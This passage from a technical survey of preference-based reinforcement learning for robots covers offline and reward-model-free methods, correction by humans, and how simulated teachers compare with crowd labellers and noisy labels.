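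The saving depends on 1.5 million labels from ten earlier tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 labels per variation. A program computed these labels from known rewards with almost no effort, but a person would have needed about 1,670 hours at four seconds per label. The method is therefore most attractive when earlier tasks already have reward formulas and the new one doesn't. If the earlier tasks have only trained policies, a program can still generate labels by ranking each task's own policy above the others.

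The few-shot method also worked with a small number of human labels. One experienced user taught a simulated arm to close a window, a task PEBBLE could not learn from the same person. On a simpler reaching task, four people gave 48 labels per policy, and the few-shot method did better for all four. Performance declined when fewer than about 75% of a person's labels agreed with the true reward.

Results on a physical arm were weaker. The policies were trained in simulation with computed labels, and they had to reach two target positions or push a block to two others. The few-shot method's average errors were 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres for reaching, against 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. For pushing, they were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, against 28.0 and 17.3. Although smaller than PEBBLE's, the few-shot method's average errors all exceeded the paper's threshold for success, which was 2.5 centimetres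 for reaching and 5 for pushing.

Pre-training on earlier tasks can also make the reward model favor unhelpful behavior. In a door-closing task, the pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, although it could have pushed the door shut. Hejna and Sadigh expect that a reward model trained from scratch would do better if the new task were very different from the old ones.

### Correcting a physical robot while it acts

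Recent work on physical robots often reuses a general-purpose network from earlier training, such as one that already recognises objects in images. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a network and has a person supervise a robot arm during training. When the arm is about to do something wrong, the person takes over with a 3D mouse. The program records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected.

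This shortens a round to a single moment, because the correction arrives in the very state where the policy errs. But the comparison is between two actions, not two clips, and no reward model learns from it. The reward is 1 when an image classifier detects that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. The preferences enter through an extra term in the actor's loss:

β(s) × (distance from the policy's action to the preferred one − distance to the rejected one)

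The gate β(*s*) is a network that decides how much the person's choice should count in each state. Training pushes it towards 0 in states where the robot was acting by itself. In states where the person stepped in, the target is

1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)]))

so the person's influence shrinks as the policy catches up. It can't shrink very far, though. With a single reward of 1 for success, and leaving aside the entropy bonus, Q-values lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73.

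After training, the arm pressed a bell from above in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to a goal in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best results among five other methods were 100%, 46% and 66%, so the arm did clearly better only on the ball task. The person had to intervene less as training went on.

On the bell task, a constant β of 0.5 lowered the success rate to 76%. A learned gate with a constant target of 0.5 still reached 100%, though the arm took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Knowing where people intervene therefore seems to matter more than the exact comparison of Q-values. When the actor was trained on preferences alone, without a reward for success, the arm succeeded only 34% of the time.

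The method also tolerated rough corrections. When people moved the arm away from danger without guiding it towards the goal, success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for a competing method that imitates the person's actions. Mo and colleagues note that learning becomes harder as tasks get longer.

### Letting teachers name what they are judging

On long tasks, it can be hard to say which of two attempts is better overall. One attempt at putting toast on a plate may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another succeeds by picking it up with the gripper. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let the teacher describe several criteria in ordinary words, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating, and compare two whole attempts on each. A single reward model, built on an existing vision-language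 model and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, takes the name of a criterion and scores an attempt on it.

The policy learns to imitate every stored attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores included in its instructions. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. In each round, the robot makes new attempts, people label them, and the refitted reward model rescores all stored attempts before the policy trains again.

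The criteria changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold a pair of shorts, the early labels were mostly about whether each fold happened at all. Once folding was reliable, the labels shifted to wrinkles and to how well the edges lined up. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people invented the criteria for this task or chose from a fixed list.)

The new method had an average success rate of 75% over four tasks on a physical arm, with 20 attempts each. Imitating only demonstrations and successful attempts gave 37%, and using a single overall preference gave 34%, even with a similar number of labels. One task favoured the new method because the robot had to put a cube in whichever bowl the user named, which an overall preference can't express. Most of the advantage remains without this task, with averages of 73%, 40% and 39%.

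Judging several criteria at once also saved time, since the teacher watches each pair of videos only once. Torne and colleagues found that people gave labels about 1.85 times as fast as with a single preference. For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced 1,477 labels under 41 names. But each of the four tasks needed 239 to 325 labelled pairs of its own, so the results don't show that a robot's fourth skill takes less labelling to teach than its first.

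## Can the live environment or the reward model be left out?

An off-policy agent learns mostly from stored experience, so it might be able to learn from that alone. DeepMind trained its robot arm this way within each round, but still tested every new policy on the physical arm. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning omits that step. Another simplification is to remove the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference labels.

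### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the usual offline method, a teacher compares clips from a fixed dataset. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores every transition in the dataset, and an offline learner then trains a policy on the scored data. The agent never acts during training, so it can't damage anything and doesn't need a simulator.

An offline agent also can't find out when it is wrong. An online agent that overestimates an untried action can try it and lower its estimate, but an offline agent keeps preferring the action. Errors in the reward model persist too, because the offline agent produces no new clips that could show the teacher how it exploits those errors.

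Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, describe the underlying problem as distribution mismatch: the best policy may behave differently from the policies that produced the data. The standard response is pessimism, which means favouring policies whose behaviour the data covers. Some algorithms penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and others lower the estimated value of unrecorded ones. Implicit Q-learning, a common choice in this field, estimates values from recorded actions only. It then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving each one a weight:

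weight = exp(A(s, a) / β)

A is the action's estimated advantage over the state's value, and β controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.72, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37.

### Datasets that need no reward

If every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and every weight is 1, so the policy imitates the data. This is enough to do well if the data comes from an expert.

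Shin, Dragan and Brown (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023) tested how often this happens in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They replaced the rewards in 17 datasets with 0 or with the dataset's average reward, then trained a learner that uses the same kind of weighting. The table shows some of their scores, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | 0 everywhere |
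|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running cheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Running cheetah, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 |

By their measure, uninformative rewards clearly hurt performance on only five of the 17 datasets, four of which contained random behaviour or journeys to many different goals. On the other 12, a good score is weak evidence for a reward model, because the policy might have scored as well without one. Some of Preference Transformer's results use hopping data from the same collection.

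Shin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that nobody had performed in the data. In one dataset, an agent moved between random points in an open square. The agent learned from a person's labels to circle the square continuously, although no recording contained a full circle. It could join pieces of different journeys because the Bellman target treats each transition separately. Another dataset held 1,000 random attempts at balancing a pole on a cart. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the data and for 111 under the trained policy.

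Six people then tried the method, giving 100 labels each. All of them taught the circling behaviour. In the medium-sized maze, the best version scored 123 with human labels, compared with 135 with the true reward.

### Making ten labels count

The method that Shin and colleagues tested, OPRL, asks about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, object that this can refine the reward in regions that the best policy would never visit. Their method trains a value function for each reward model in an ensemble. It then looks for the two clips, and the two value functions V₁ and V₂, that give the largest value of

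|(V₁(first) − V₂(first)) − (V₁(second) − V₂(second))|

Suppose V₁ values the clips at 10 and 4, and V₂ values them at 5 and 9. The expression is |(10 − 5) − (4 − 9)| = 10, and the teacher's answer will support one value function over the other because they rank the clips differently. If V₂ valued the clips at 5 and −1, it would still differ from V₁ by 5 on each clip, but the expression would be 0 because both functions would value the first clip 6 higher than the second.

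OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor, typically to about 0.7, for the transitions whose Q-values are most uncertain. A next-state value of 10 then adds 7 to the target instead of 9.9, so overestimating that value raises the target less.

With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 61 on 24 robot-arm tasks. IDRL, which also chooses informative queries, averaged 53, while Preference Transformer averaged 36 and OPRL 33. All four methods used implicit Q-learning, with five runs per task. On seven tasks, the lower discount factor gave an average of 58 with random queries, 57 with disagreement-based queries and 83 with OPRIDE's queries. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, accounted for about two-thirds of the gain from OPRIDE's queries over random ones.

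Yang's group also checked whether the tasks needed a reward at all. Here are the scores for seven tasks, alongside those of the methods that used ten labels:

| Task | 0 everywhere | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 8 | 2 | 1 | 42 | 59 |
| Disassembling | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 27 |
| Hammering | 38 | 16 | 30 | 34 | 50 |
| Pushing | 58 | 11 | 17 | 31 | 59 |
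| Pushing past a wall | 82 | 7 | 75 | 89 | 102 |
| Soccer | 33 | 34 | 51 | 44 | 45 |
| Sweeping | 29 | 7 | 8 | 73 | 79 |
| Average | 37 | 12 | 27 | 46 | 60 |

On average, OPRL and Preference Transformer did worse with ten labels than the same kind of learner did with no reward information. A poor reward model can steer the policy away from competent behaviour it would otherwise have imitated. OPRIDE did better than the learner with no reward information on all seven tasks, but the difference on the pushing task is too small to count as an improvement.

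More labels can't make up for missing data. OPRIDE's theoretical bound on the policy's shortfall has one term for the size of the dataset and another for the number of labels. Collecting four times as many labels halves the second term but doesn't change the first.

### Learning about the environment before the labels arrive

Unlabelled data can also show what each action leads to. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use it to train two networks, F and B, before any labels arrive. For a given action and a given later state, F and B together estimate how often the agent will visit that state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by the reward in each state and adding up the results gives the Q-value. This simplifies to

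Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z = average of B(s)·r(s) over the dataset

The vector z contains a few hundred numbers that describe the task. Given z, the program can derive a policy without learning a new Q-function.

The labels only have to determine z. The program averages B over each clip, which gives b⁺ for the preferred clip and b⁻ for the other, and minimises

loss = −log [exp(z·b⁺) / (exp(z·b⁺) + exp(z·b⁻))]

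This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of B's outputs. The method, FB-PbRL, therefore has no separate reward network but still assumes that a reward exists. With B fixed, finding z is a convex problem. A second stage then adjusts F, B and z together.

The researchers avoided D4RL for their main tests because of its problem with uninformative rewards. They used 16 simulated tasks, with data from agents that had explored without a reward, and 2,000 labels from a simulated teacher. FB-PbRL averaged about 700 points out of 1,000, and OPRL averaged 375. On the four-legged tasks, cutting the labels to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. FB-PbRL failed when an agent had to reach the bottom right corner of a square, where it scored 6 points and OPRL scored 53. The data contained few visits to that corner.

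### Carrying preferences into online training

*PrefO2O* uses offline labels from earlier tasks to train an agent online on a new one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human labels for each of the earlier tasks, usually two or three. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and another compresses the difference between two clips' lists. Training pushes these compressed differences toward a similar average and spread in every task. A reward model learns from the same labels.

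PEBBLE then trains on the new task, starting with this reward model. To keep updating the model without a teacher, the program matches new pairs of clips with labelled pairs from earlier tasks. It uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Each new pair is then labelled by a vote among the labels of the pairs matched to it.

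Suppose 70% of a new pair's matches favour the first clip. The program labels the first clip as better, with a confidence of 0.7, and multiplies that confidence by a factor that measures how closely the new pair resembles the old data. The factor is 0.37 for a pair that the compression network reconstructs with an average error, and 0.14 for a pair with twice that error. The final weights are 0.26 and 0.10, so unfamiliar pairs have less influence on the reward.

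In simulation, PrefO2O matched or outperformed PEBBLE trained on labels computed from the new task's true reward. Transferring preferences from a different kind of robot lowered performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and moved objects into a container in six of ten. PEARL, an earlier transfer method that compares raw states and actions, succeeded twice at stacking and once at moving objects.

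Labels from other tasks can teach general qualities, such as approaching an object directly and moving smoothly, but they seem less likely to show whether a robot should open a drawer or close it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer remains unsolved when preferences depend on something absent from the earlier tasks.

### Fitting the policy directly to the labels

All of these methods learn a reward in some form. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) instead fit the policy to the labels in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They assume that people judge clips by regret, and they use soft actor-critic's entropy bonus to avoid estimating regret separately.

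With that bonus, the best policy chooses each action with probability

π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(Q\*(s, a′)/α)

The value of the state, V\*(s), is α times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The denominator therefore equals exp(V\*(s)/α), and taking logarithms gives

α·log π\*(a|s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the negative of the action's regret. For example, suppose α is 1 and a state has two actions worth 2 and 1. The state's value is log(e² + e) = 2.31, so the regrets are 0.31 and 1.31. The best policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31.

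The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace regret in the preference formula. Each clip gets the score

S = sum over steps of γᵗ·α·log π(a|s)

and training minimises the usual loss, −log [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))]. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other clip 0.6 and 0.5. With α = 1 and no discounting, the predicted chance of the teacher's answer is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40%. Training makes the preferred clip's actions more likely and the other clip's actions less likely.

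This also removes the undetermined constant that can reverse a task's goal, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited labels from a teacher who follows the regret formula.

With limited labels, the policy can drift towards actions that no clip contains. Halving all four probabilities in the example leaves the prediction at 40%, but the lost probability has to go to other actions. Hejna's group therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.32 for the original probabilities and 1.87 for the halved ones, so training favours recorded actions. (Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models, is the special case in which clips are one step long and start in the same state.)

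### Other ways to avoid a reward model

Inverse preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh published in 2023, keeps the Q-function and rearranges the Bellman equation to recover the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′)

If an action has a Q-value of 8, the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. The program puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the Q-function on the preference labels, so there is no separate reward network that could become inconsistent with the Q-function.

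Xu and colleagues use an ordinary offline learner without a reward network. They give every step of a preferred clip a reward of 1 and every step of a rejected clip a reward of −1. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears twice, these values fit the labels best, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected clips' rewards always lowers the loss. But steps outside the labelled clips get no reward.

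*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes both the reward model and the critic but keeps the live environment. The current policy gathers fresh experience, and the method uses several votes on each pair of clips to estimate how much better one is than the other. If 44 of 50 votes favour one clip, the estimated gap is log(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.0. The method then makes the better clip's actions more likely, in proportion to the gap. It uses each batch of experience for several updates before discarding it.

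In the longest tasks on three simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable clip length outperformed three other methods that use no reward model. But it needs feedback throughout training. For a 1,000-step task with 20-step clips, the reported settings imply about 2,250 clip pairs per update, or about 11 million votes over 100 updates at 50 votes per pair. The votes were all simulated, and Assmus and colleagues recommend the method only where feedback is easy to get.

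### Results with equal numbers of labels

Removing the reward model saves computation. When learning from images, contrastive preference learning trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while learning a reward and then running implicit Q-learning trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours. The policy also doesn't have to adapt to a changing reward, and there are no stored rewards to relabel.

Leaving out the reward model mainly removes the ability to score unlabelled data. Five hundred labels, each comparing two 64-step clips, cover at most 64,000 steps. A reward model can score the rest of a million-step dataset, while contrastive preference learning can use the unlabelled steps only for imitation.

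Hejna and colleagues compared the two approaches on six robot-arm tasks, using the same 10,000 simulated labels. Contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the agent observed positions directly, and about equally well on most tasks when it learned from images. The labels were based on regret, as contrastive preference learning assumes. They argue that such labels should help the reward model too, since the optimal advantage is an easy reward to learn from.

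With only 100 or 500 human labels, the method needed an additional network that predicts which of two whole clips a person would prefer. This network was used to label more pairs, but it made the method less simple. The table shows scores on the same human labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, medium and expert data | 100 | 100 | 110 | 109 |
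| Walking, replay data | 500 | 72 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopping, medium and expert data | 100 | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| Hopping, replay data | 500 | 60 | 79 | 72 |
| Average | | 80 | 88 | 85 |

These results favour neither approach. Shin and colleagues found that uninformative rewards worked about as well as true ones on some datasets, including the two hopping datasets.

The FB-PbRL experiments offer a broader comparison, using 2,000 simulated labels. DPPO and OPPO have no reward model, whereas OPRL and LiRE do. However, OPRL also chooses its own queries, and LiRE learns from ranked lists of clips.

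| Tasks | DPPO | OPPO | LiRE | OPRL | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 276 | 622 |
| Two-legged robot | 242 | 248 | 233 | 254 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 309 | 569 | 379 | 631 | 847 |
| Reaching a corner | 16 | 24 | 102 | 338 | 571 |

OPRL, which learns a reward model, outperformed DPPO and OPPO, which don't, on all four groups of tasks, so leaving out the reward model is no advantage in itself. With human labels, which method did better depended on the task. DPPO scored 76 and 75 on two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen, while LiRE, which also learns a reward model, scored 5 and 14. LiRE succeeded at pressing a button 70% of the time, compared with 50% for DPPO.

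In the fairest test, which changed only the reward model, adding a Bradley-Terry reward model to FB-PbRL lowered its average scores to 537 on the cheetah tasks, 601 on the two-legged tasks and 714 on the four-legged tasks, so fitting the labels directly helped. Even with the reward model, FB-PbRL scored well above OPRL on the cheetah and two-legged tasks and moderately above it on the four-legged tasks. Most of its lead therefore probably came from what it had learned about the environment before it received any labels.

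## Do results with simulated teachers hold for real people?

Most comparisons between methods use a simulated teacher because they need more labels than people can reasonably give. Cheng and colleagues tested how well five methods worked with wrong labels by running each method ten times at each of five error rates. On the button-pressing task, every run used at least 10,000 labels. At four seconds per label, labeling for that task alone would have taken a person about 2,800 hours.

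A simulated teacher also lets researchers score the agent exactly, using the same formula that produced the labels. But an agent can then get a perfect score for behaviour that people would dislike. The simulated labels are computed from the exact reward of every step, and they don't become less reliable through fatigue or when a person would find a pair hard to compare.

### Simulated teachers with human weaknesses

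The benchmark *B-Pref* includes simulated teachers that imitate some human weaknesses. The program handles each query in four steps:

1. If neither clip's total true reward reaches a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals are close enough, it answers with a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks the first clip with probability P₁.
4. It reverses that choice with probability ε, the mistake rate.

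The probability in step 3 is

P₁ = exp(β·W₁) / (exp(β·W₁) + exp(β·W₂))

where W is a weighted sum of the true rewards in a clip of *H* steps:

W = γᴴ⁻¹·r₁ + γᴴ⁻²·r₂ + … + r_H

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher sum of rewards. If the sums differ by 0.7, the teacher picks the better clip 50% of the time at β = 0, 67% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 5. An infinite β removes the randomness. The discount γ imitates short memory by giving earlier steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight.

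The threshold for ties can depend on how well the agent performs. Cheng's group set it to a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. If that average is 30, the teacher calls two clips equal when their total rewards are within 3 of each other.

The benchmark starts from a perfect teacher and changes one setting at a time. A low β causes wrong answers mainly on pairs with similar sums, while a high ε causes them equally often on all pairs. When the sums differ by 5, a teacher with β = 1 gets fewer than 1% of pairs wrong, but one with ε = 0.1 gets 10% wrong.

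### Ties help and mistakes hurt

Agents learning four-legged walking, the hardest of the benchmark's walking tasks, did better with a teacher that could skip queries or declare ties than with one that always named the better clip. Random and mistaken answers often led to poor performance.

A tie may help because it contains information that a forced choice leaves out. Suppose the true total rewards of two clips are 30.0 and 30.1. A perfect teacher picks the second clip, and training keeps widening the gap between the predicted totals. A tie trains the model to predict equal totals, which is much closer to the truth.

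Cheng's group found the same pattern with PEBBLE, but not with every method. On four-legged walking, PEBBLE scored 620 with a perfect teacher, 743 with ties and 776 with skipped queries. Meta-Reward-Net scored 683, 667 and 653 in the same three conditions. These differences are uncertain because there were only five runs each, with standard deviations of up to 298.

Wrong labels can also change which method looks best. SURF outperformed PEBBLE in its original tests on two-legged walking, where the teacher made no mistakes. When Cheng's group made 10% to 30% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE averaged 692 and SURF averaged 211. SURF uses its own confident predictions as extra training labels, so a wrong label from the teacher can lead it to produce more wrong labels.

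### A crowd and a program teach the same robot

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a perfect simulated teacher with a crowd of 2,033 people from 46 countries. Each taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips by choosing one, choosing a tie or saying that they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label.

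Agents received 100 labels in each of ten rounds. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. The table shows the agents' scores as a percentage of what an agent trained on the benchmark's reward earned over the same period.

| Task | Crowd, during labelling | Simulated, during labelling | Crowd, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 59 | 60 | 61 | 96 |
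| Walking | 56 | 54 | 80 | 91 |
| Running | 40 | 42 | 53 | 60 |

Labels from people and from the simulated teacher worked about equally well until the last round. After that, the agents taught by the simulated teacher did better, especially at standing.

The crowd did better than the simulated teacher at the start. In the first round, both teachers judged the same clips of nearly random movement. After 20,000 more steps, agents trained by the crowd scored 66%, 87% and 101% on standing, walking and running, against 54%, 69% and 96% for those trained by the simulated teacher. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd had an advantage because it used ties and the simulated teacher never did, an explanation that fits the *B-Pref* result.

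On the running task, agents trained on the crowd's labels did about as well as agents trained on the program's, even though the crowd and the program gave the same first-round label for only 58% of pairs. Some of the mismatches were pairs the crowd called ties, a label the program could not give.

Why the crowd's agents fell behind later is less clear. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find clips harder to judge once the behaviour is close to the goal. But people's agreement with one another rose during training, from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By the later rounds, people mostly agreed about standing, even though their labels matched the program's least on that task. They seem more likely to have had a different idea of good standing from the program's than to have made random mistakes.

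Choosing only the pairs people agreed on most did not reliably help. After one round of labelling, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 55% on standing and 56% on walking, while agents trained on random pairs scored 66% and 87%. On running, the agents trained on the pairs with the most agreement scored slightly higher.

This is good evidence that simulated labels can stand in for a crowd's majority vote during much of training. A single teacher's labels would be noisier than the majority vote of fifty. The study used only one learning method, so it can't show whether the method that works best with a simulated teacher also works best with people.

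### Does the ranking of methods carry over?

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) partially tested this in *Uni-RLHF* with a larger set of crowd labels. They hired about 100 people with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning to provide the labels, then used them to train agents offline, with either a standard reward model or a transformer like the one in Preference Transformer. They then repeated the training with simulated labels.

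The table shows average scores for implicit Q-learning and two other offline learners, conservative Q-learning and TD3BC. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and TD3BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Learner | Tasks | Standard, simulated | Transformer, simulated | Standard, crowd | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | Locomotion | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
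| | Maze | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| | Robot hand | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Locomotion | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| | Maze | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| | Robot hand | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| | Maze | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| | Robot hand | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The transformer did better in four of the nine rows with simulated labels and in eight with crowd labels. Most of the differences are small, and each result averages only three runs. But for TD3BC on locomotion, switching from simulated to crowd labels reversed a large difference between the reward models, so a researcher with only simulated labels would have chosen the one that did worse with people. The pattern also fits Preference Transformer's argument that people judge a clip by more than the sum of its steps.

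Overall, crowd labels worked at least as well as simulated labels. On each of five Atari games, agents trained on 2,000 crowd labels scored higher than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, though the difference was large only on Breakout (34 against 3) and Q\*bert (11,300 against 8,200). In three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with simulated labels, and 70% with a hand-written eight-factor reward.

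These experiments can't reproduce the late gap that Metcalf's group found, because an offline agent never produces new clips for the crowd to judge. Some of the datasets also come from the collection where Shin and colleagues found that agents could do well with an uninformative reward.

### Are people wrong when they disagree with the reward?

In a simulation, a label that contradicts the true reward is wrong by definition, but when a person's label contradicts that same reward, it could be a mistake or a sign that the reward is missing something.

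In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window, with 400 queries in total. They sometimes preferred the clip with the lower total reward. They could see the totals, so these choices probably weren't mistakes. The reward for this task depends on how far the window has opened and how close the gripper is to the handle. It has no term for smooth movement, so a clumsy clip can score higher than a smooth one. The study doesn't report how often the volunteers chose the lower total, and five people are too few to show how common such preferences are.

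People can also prefer behaviour that doesn't serve their own goal. In the 2018 Atari study, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agents played worse. A short clip shows an action but often not its consequences.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a test by Cheng's group. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a hand-written reward, but the robot learned to do consecutive backflips.

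If those disagreements had been random, 100 labels would have provided only about 3 bits of information about that reward, because a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 40% of the time provides 0.03 bits. It seems more likely that the disagreements were concentrated on close pairs, or that the students had a different idea of a good backflip. The reward was the formula from the 2017 study, where it produced less elegant flips than a person's comparisons did.

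It would be fairer to have people who gave no labels compare the trained agents, because scoring the agents with the benchmark's reward means treating that reward as correct wherever people disagree with it.

The same problem affects attempts to improve label quality. In one driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave labellers five worked examples and discarded labels from people who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. Agreement with the experts reached 98%. Filtering labellers this way should remove careless answers, but it also removes answers from people who understand the task and want something different from the experts.

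### Filtering out suspect labels

RIME, Cheng's variant of PEBBLE, has a filter that measures how strongly a label contradicts the reward model. The filter uses the label's loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the teacher's answer.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

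−log(1 − exp(−ρ))

For ρ = 0.1, the loss threshold is 2.35 before any margin is added. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it treated as correct at the last update. It then adds a margin that shrinks during training, because a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. RIME drops labels with a loss between the threshold and 6.9, and reverses those above 6.9, to which the model gives a probability of less than 0.1%.

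RIME scored an average of 838 on two-legged walking across error rates from 10% to 30%, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. It nearly doubled PEBBLE's score on four-legged walking, from 209 to 416, and raised the success rate at pressing a button from 50% to 86%. The two methods did equally well on the running cheetah.

RIME also did better than PEBBLE when the students taught the backflip. Each student labelled clips from both methods in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced them. The labelling took about five minutes per person, or 20 minutes including waiting time.

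Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels. When 30% of the labels were wrong, doubling their number raised RIME's walking score from 493 to 741 and its success rate at pressing a button from 39% to 80%. A simpler filter drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the highest loss. It did nearly as well as RIME on four-legged walking and pressing a button, but clearly worse on two-legged walking and hammering.

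A rough reward formula can also protect against wrong labels. In the residual reward experiments, 10% wrong labels cut Meta-Reward-Net's success rate at pressing a button to 16%, but adding a distance formula raised it to 99%. With 15% wrong labels, the success rate was 2% without the formula and 46% with it. The formula contained part of the hidden reward, so it could guide the agent even where the labels were wrong.

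### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME's filter works best when wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard pairs. The reward model can be confident on an easy pair, so a wrong label there has a high loss. If the pair is close, the model may give each answer a 50% chance. A wrong label then has a loss of only 0.69, the same as a correct one, and the filter keeps it. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the filter is less likely to catch them.

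In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with labeling errors that depend on what the clips show. They reversed labels on pairs with similar movements, on pairs that differed in how hard the robot's joints were working, or on pairs whose predicted rewards were close. Some tests combined two of these rules. The table shows RIME's average scores over five runs.

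| Where the errors fall | Two-legged, 10% wrong | Two-legged, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Four-legged, 10% | Four-legged, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all pairs | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Different joint effort | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Close predicted rewards | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
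| Similar movements and close predicted rewards | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, targeted errors lowered performance more than evenly spread errors in 83% of cases. But many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and in two-legged walking, evenly spread errors often did more harm. Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar clips can be less harmful because such clips usually deserve similar rewards.

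They also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of the tests on the running cheetah, 37% on two-legged walking and 44% on four-legged walking. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so the results count against RIME only on the cheetah. RUNE was usually the most stable, and SURF often did worst.

RIME's original results also need another check. On two-legged walking, with 30% of the labels wrong and the errors spread evenly, Cheng's group reported a score of 741, while Li's group measured 363 with apparently the same number of labels.

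All the targeted errors were simulated. The rule based on close predicted rewards is especially artificial, because a person doesn't know which pairs the reward model finds difficult. Li and colleagues leave open how often people make each kind of error. (They also found that the mistakes of machine labellers tend to fall on similar images.)

### Learning from teachers who disagree

When many people give labels, two of them may answer the same query differently. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, try to stop these contradictions from making the reward fluctuate.

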